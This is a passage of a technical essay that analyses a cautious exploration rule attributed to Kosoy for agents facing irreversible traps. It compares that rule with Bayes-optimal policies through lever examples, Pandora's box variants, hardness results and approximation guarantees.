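Suppose again that a test reveals whether the lever is good and lowers long-run value by c. An agent that follows the rule runs the test if c is small, then pulls the lever only if it is good. If c is large, the agent assumes the lever is bad and takes the safe action.

A narrow definition of "cheap" includes only tests that a Bayes-optimal agent would run, which means that c must be less than half the smaller of p and 1 − p. The rule then gives these results:

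| p | c | Bayes-optimal choice | Bayes-optimal value | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | test | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | safe action | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | test | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | test | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | pull untested | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The two policies differ only when the lever is probably good and testing it would lower the expected reward. Suppose p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and c any value between 0 and 0.25, the most that any such test is worth. The policies then differ in a quarter of cases. The Bayes-optimal agent averages 0.667 and the rule 0.583, while always pulling and never pulling both average 0.5. The rule therefore gains half as much over these simple policies as the Bayes-optimal agent does, though a different distribution of p and c would give a different figure.

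The narrow definition of a cheap test doesn't suit a cautious agent very well. It excludes the test at p = 0.9 and c = 0.1 because pulling without testing would be better, but an agent that follows the rule would take the safe action instead. A broad definition therefore counts a test as cheap if testing is better than the safe action, which is true when c is less than half of p. The agent then runs the test in the last row of the table and gets 0.85 instead of 0.5. Its average over the same range of cases rises to 0.646, about 97 per cent of the optimum.

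Neither definition guarantees a fixed fraction of the Bayes-optimal value. Suppose that no test exists and the safe action gives s instead of 0.5. At p = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls and gets 0.9 in expectation, while an agent following the rule gets s. That is a tenth of the optimum when s = 0.09 and a hundredth when s = 0.009.

Under the narrow definition, the agent still refuses the test when c = 0.1 and settles for a nearly worthless safe action, although it has very little to lose by pulling the lever. Avoiding a bad lever gains it only s, so the test is worth at most (1 − p)s, or 0.009 when s = 0.09.

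### Allowing the agent to bet

One repair is to let the agent pull an untested lever when doing so has a higher expected reward than any cautious plan. This makes the rule exactly Bayes-optimal when there is one lever, but not when there are several. Economists and computer scientists have studied a problem very similar to the case with several levers.

In Pandora's problem, which Martin Weitzman introduced in 1979, a searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown value drawn independently from a known distribution. The searcher can open boxes, each at a known cost, and finally takes one prize, which ends the search and is therefore as permanent as pulling the lever. Weitzman required the searcher to open a box before taking it. Laura Doval dropped that requirement in 2018, which gives the searcher the same three choices as the agent at the lever: test an option,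 take it untested, or leave it alone.

Beyhaghi and Kleinberg (2019), in *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection*, compare two simple policies for Doval's version. One follows Weitzman's solution and never takes an unopened box, much as Kosoy's rule does under the broad definition. The other opens nothing and takes the box with the highest expected value. The better of the two always achieves at least half the optimum. The optimal policy's expected payoff has two parts: what it earns from opened boxes, after subtracting the costs of opening, and what it earns from unopened ones. The first policy earns at least as much as the opened-box part and the second at least as much as the unopened-box part, so the better one earns at least half the total.

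The share can be close to one half. Suppose box A contains 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, and opening it is free. Box B contains 2 or nothing with equal probability, and opening it costs 1. The cautious policy opens A and earns 1 on average, since opening B costs as much as B yields on average. The betting policy also earns 1 on average, whichever box it takes. The best policy opens A and, if it is empty, takes B unopened, for an average payoff of 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99.

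An agent can do better by deciding in advance which box, if any, it may take unopened. It then treats that box as a prize worth its expected value and opens any other box before taking it. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg call this a committing policy. In the example, committing to B gives the full 1.99. With n boxes, only n + 1 such policies are worth considering, so the agent can evaluate them all. Beyhaghi and Kleinberg proved that the best one achieves at least 63 per cent of the optimum, or 80 per cent with two boxes. In *Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection: Optimal Structure and a PTAS*, Beyhaghi and Cai (2022) proved the 80 per cent guarantee for any number of boxes.

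A rule of this kind guarantees a constant share of the Bayes-optimal value, at least where tests are harmless and the options are independent. But it is less pessimistic than Kosoy's rule. At p = 0.9, the repaired rule leaves the agent with a 10 per cent chance of receiving nothing forever whenever testing would give up too much reward.

### Small risks that add up

In Pandora's problem, an agent that runs a test can lose only the fee. Real tests can do permanent damage, and an agent that judges each risk separately may accept too many. Suppose each of 1,000 tests has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving the agent with nothing forever. No single test lowers expected value by more than 0.001, so a budget of 0.01 per question allows all of them, but the probability that at least one ruins the agent is about 0.63.

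Comparing each test's risk with its benefit helps only if the agent recalculates as its reward rises. Suppose it starts with a safe reward of 0.2 per step, and each test it survives raises that reward by 0.0003. The first test has an expected loss of 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002 and a gain of 0.0003, so it is worth running. An agent that keeps using these figures runs all 1,000 tests. Its reward is 0.5 if it survives, but its expected reward is 0.184, less than it had at the start. An agent that recalculates before each test accounts for having more to lose as its reward rises. It stops after 333 tests with an expected reward of 0.215, which is the Bayes-optimal result.

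Another remedy is to limit the total risk over the agent's lifetime. A limit of 1 per cent allows ten tests, after which the expected reward is about 0.201. The agent is much more likely to survive, but gains very little. If the tests differed in risk and benefit, it would also have to choose which ones to run within the limit. This choice is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard but easy to approximate when the benefits add up.

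Moldovan and Abbeel constrain a whole exploration plan by requiring a minimum probability that the agent can return. They describe the version an agent can compute as guaranteed safe but potentially sub-optimal. In one of their small grid worlds, an explorer that had to be certain of returning did not move east, even though the exploration bonuses there were much higher. It did move east when the required probability was lower.

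### Cheap questions that aren't worth asking

A budget for each question also doesn't account for what the answer is worth, and the waste adds up. An agent that asks 100 harmless questions, each lowering its value by 0.005, loses 0.5 in total, as much as the lever's safe action is worth.

The agent can avoid this by asking only when the answer is worth more than what the agent loses by asking. In Beyhaghi and Kleinberg's example, a firm already has strong evidence for a job candidate. If an interview is unlikely to change the decision, the firm may do better to hire without one.

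This refinement works for an isolated question, but the value of one answer can depend on others. Doval described a problem with three boxes in which the best policy opens a particular box first, then chooses between the other two based on what it finds. No fixed ranking of the boxes produces that policy. Similarly, one reading of the gauge was worth nothing, but two were worth something. An agent therefore has to evaluate groups and sequences of questions, and the number of these grows very quickly.

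### When the cost is uncertain

So far the agent has known how much it could lose by testing. Now suppose that p = 0.5 and the test is free, but the kit may be faulty. With probability 0.4, using it leaves the agent with nothing forever.

An agent that assumes the worst about the kit never uses it. An agent that averages over its uncertainty expects 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 from the test, less than the safe action's 0.5, so it doesn't use the kit either. But suppose the agent can inspect the kit first, at a cost of 0.01. If the kit works, the agent tests the lever, and if it is faulty, the agent takes the safe action. This plan has an expected value of

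0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.64.

An agent following the rule can miss this plan even if it measures the loss from settling a question as the smallest expected loss of any plan that always settles it. The good plan doesn't qualify, because it leaves the question about the lever unsettled when the kit is faulty. Among the plans that do qualify, the one with the smallest expected loss is to inspect the kit, use it if it works, and otherwise pull the lever to find out. Its expected loss is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.11, so an agent that accepts a loss of at most 0.05 judges this too high and never inspects the kit.

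Knowing whether the kit works is useful only because the agent may then test the lever, so the agent must consider the lever before it can judge whether the kit's condition matters. Inspecting the kit might also carry risks that the agent could investigate. A Bayes-optimal agent needs no special rule for such chains of investigation, because it evaluates them together using the Bellman equation.

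### The difficulty of pricing information

Each of these refinements brings the rule closer to Bayes-optimality by making the agent plan further ahead. To calculate exactly how much the answer to a question is worth, the agent needs the Bayes-optimal values with and without that answer, but the purpose of the rule was to avoid computing them.

Pandora's problem shows how abruptly the difficulty can increase. If the searcher must open a box before taking it, each box has an index σ that depends only on its own prize v and its cost c:

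E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c.

A box's index is the guaranteed prize at which the searcher would be indifferent between keeping that prize and paying to look inside the box. The best policy opens boxes in descending order of index and stops when the best prize found so far exceeds every remaining index. For a lever that costs c to test and gives a reward of 1 with probability p, the index is 1 − c/p, which is about 0.89 at p = 0.9 and c = 0.1. This exceeds the safe action's 0.5, so the agent tests the lever, as it does under the broad definition of "cheap".

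If the searcher may also take a box unopened, finding the best policy is NP-hard. Fu, Li and Liu (2022), in *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection: Hardness and Approximation Scheme*, proved this even for prizes that can only be 0, ½ or 1. In the cases they constructed, the best policy has a simple form:

- If it finds a prize of 1, it takes it.
- If it finds a prize of ½, it keeps that as a fallback and continues with Weitzman's method.
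- If every box except the last is empty, it takes the last one unopened.

The only remaining choice, the order of the boxes, is the hard part. Leaving an expensive box until last may save the cost of opening it, but it may be so promising that the searcher would like to open it early. The problem becomes easy if every prize is either 0 or 1.

The rule therefore has a fast exact solution in this setting if it forbids betting, but it then guarantees no fixed share of the optimum. Allowing bets provides that guarantee but makes the exact solution hard to find. Fu and colleagues, and independently Beyhaghi and Cai, found approximation methods that come within any chosen percentage of the optimum in polynomial time, although the time rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

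Approximating the value of information badly can be as harmful as ignoring it. *Bayesian Exploration Networks* (Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2023) proves that existing Bayesian methods can be arbitrarily far from Bayes-optimal when they estimate the values of actions directly, without modelling how the environment works. Some of these methods use what the paper calls a myopic approximation, which leaves out how the agent's beliefs will change as it learns. In the tiger problem, a standard example, an agent must open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It can listen before choosing, but an agent that doesn't expect to learn anything has no reason to do so.

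Fellows and colleagues built a network that accounts for future learning, and tested it on a larger version of the tiger problem, recast as a search-and-rescue mission. It solved the task, while idealised versions of two leading methods failed. It came close to Bayes-optimal behaviour after a few steps of optimisation for each observation. This suggests that in some problems an agent may not need to calculate the value of learning exactly, as long as it doesn't ignore that value altogether.

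### What the hardness results leave open

The hardness proofs described earlier imply that no polynomial-time version of Kosoy's rule can guarantee much more than 7/8 of the Bayes-optimal value unless P = NP. A polynomial-time version that guaranteed 7/8 would therefore be close to the best possible.

A fast algorithm can guarantee at least 1/N of the Bayes-optimal value, where N is the number of hypotheses. It multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the best value achievable if that hypothesis is true, then follows the best policy for the hypothesis with the largest product. The products add up to at least the Bayes-optimal value, so the largest is at least 1/N of it. (This argument, like the lever calculations, doesn't come from a published source.) The resulting policy is still reckless, so guaranteeing a share of expected reward evidently doesn't ensure safety. At p = 0.4, it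 compares 0.4 × 1 with 0.6 × 0.5 and pulls the lever, for an expected reward of 0.4 instead of 0.5. But in the lever problem it always gets at least half the optimum, while Kosoy's rule can get less.

Active search is harder still. An agent has a limited number of queries and tries to find as many items of a rare, valuable kind as it can. Jiang and colleagues proved in 2017 that no polynomial-time policy guarantees any constant share of the optimum. Their proof uses cases where the agent can't locate hidden valuable items without exponential work. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) extends the result to agents that also have a cheaper test. Even if that test is perfectly accurate, it doesn't help in these cases unless the agent can use it an exponential number of times. The result doesn't transfer directly to Kosoy's setting, because the agent there has an explicit list of hypotheses.

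Structure can also make the problem much easier. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Guha and Munagala, 2013) studies bandits with independent arms in which the agent can never return to an arm it has stopped playing. Despite these irreversible decisions, a fast algorithm guarantees almost half the optimal reward, whatever the horizon, the number of arms or the priors. It first finds a plan for each arm alone, subject to limits that the arms share, such as the total number of pulls, and then schedules these plans one after another. This setting is more forgiving than the lever problem, where a bad pull ruins every option, because giving up one arm leaves the rest unharmed.

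Planning is also easier when the agent is sure to identify its environment soon, but Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that a designer will seldom know in advance how long that takes. Their method of grouping similar beliefs has a performance guarantee, but a weak one. If each belief lies within a distance δ of the one that represents it, the loss over H steps is at most

4δ(H − 1)H².

Keeping the loss to at most 1 in total reward over 100 steps requires a δ of about 0.00000025. With two hypotheses, a δ that small requires about two million representative beliefs, and adding a third hypothesis roughly squares that number. A much coarser grouping may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't show when.

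### Kosoy's two requirements

In a summary of open problems about traps, Kosoy listed what she would want from an approximation to Bayes-optimality and said she could only speculate about how to achieve it.

1. The algorithm should guarantee some minimum expected reward relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. Theorists should also establish an upper limit on what any polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, and the two should not be too far apart.
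2. If there are no traps, the algorithm should become Bayes-optimal as the agent becomes more patient, with a regret bound close to the best possible. If there are only small traps, the loss should be in proportion to them.

The rule does worse than the reckless policy above on the first requirement, because it guarantees no fixed share even with two hypotheses. For general problems with traps, the gap between the guarantees of 1/N and about 7/8 is wide, and it grows with the number of hypotheses.

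The rule fares better under the second requirement. Without traps, the loss from resolving any question shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so when γ is close enough to 1 the agent can explore much as an optimist would. How close its regret would be to the best possible depends on how it explores, which Kosoy's wording does not specify.

Small traps are a harder case for the rule. Suppose that p = 0.5 and a bad pull permanently lowers the reward from 0.5 to 0.49, while a good pull still raises it to 1. The Bayes-optimal agent pulls, for an expected reward of 0.745. If "cheap" means that the loss from resolving the uncertainty goes to zero as the agent becomes more patient, the rule forbids the pull, because the expected loss from the trap stays at 0.005. The agent then gets 0.5, giving up 0.245 in expected reward to avoid a trap that could lower its reward by only 0.01.

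A budget of 0.01 allows this pull, but the same problem arises with larger losses. If a bad pull lowered the reward by 0.03, the expected loss would be 0.015, and the agent would again refuse. Any sharp cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable losses produces such a jump. The version of the rule that assigns a reward value to each unit of information has no such cutoff and pulls in both cases, but it is no longer pessimistic at all.

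### The missing comparison

No published proof or experiment appears to compare Kosoy's rule with the exact Bayes-optimal policy, even on small problems. The closest work is by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who calculated Bayes-optimal policies for small finite sets of MDPs and also studied posterior sampling, but their agents were not cautious in Kosoy's sense. The researchers wanted to identify the worst prior an agent could face, and found that policies designed for that prior were more robust than policies designed for a uniform one.

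Their question also matters for the rule, because an agent's prior may be wrong. Suppose an agent believes that p = 0.9 and can run the test at c = 0.1. The Bayes-optimal policy for that belief pulls the lever without testing it, while the rule with the broad definition of "cheap" runs the test. If the belief is correct, the rule gets 0.85 and the Bayes-optimal policy gets 0.9. If only 30 per cent of such levers are good, the rule gets 0.55 and the same policy gets 0.3. In this example, the rule does better whenever the true proportion of good levers is below 80 per cent.
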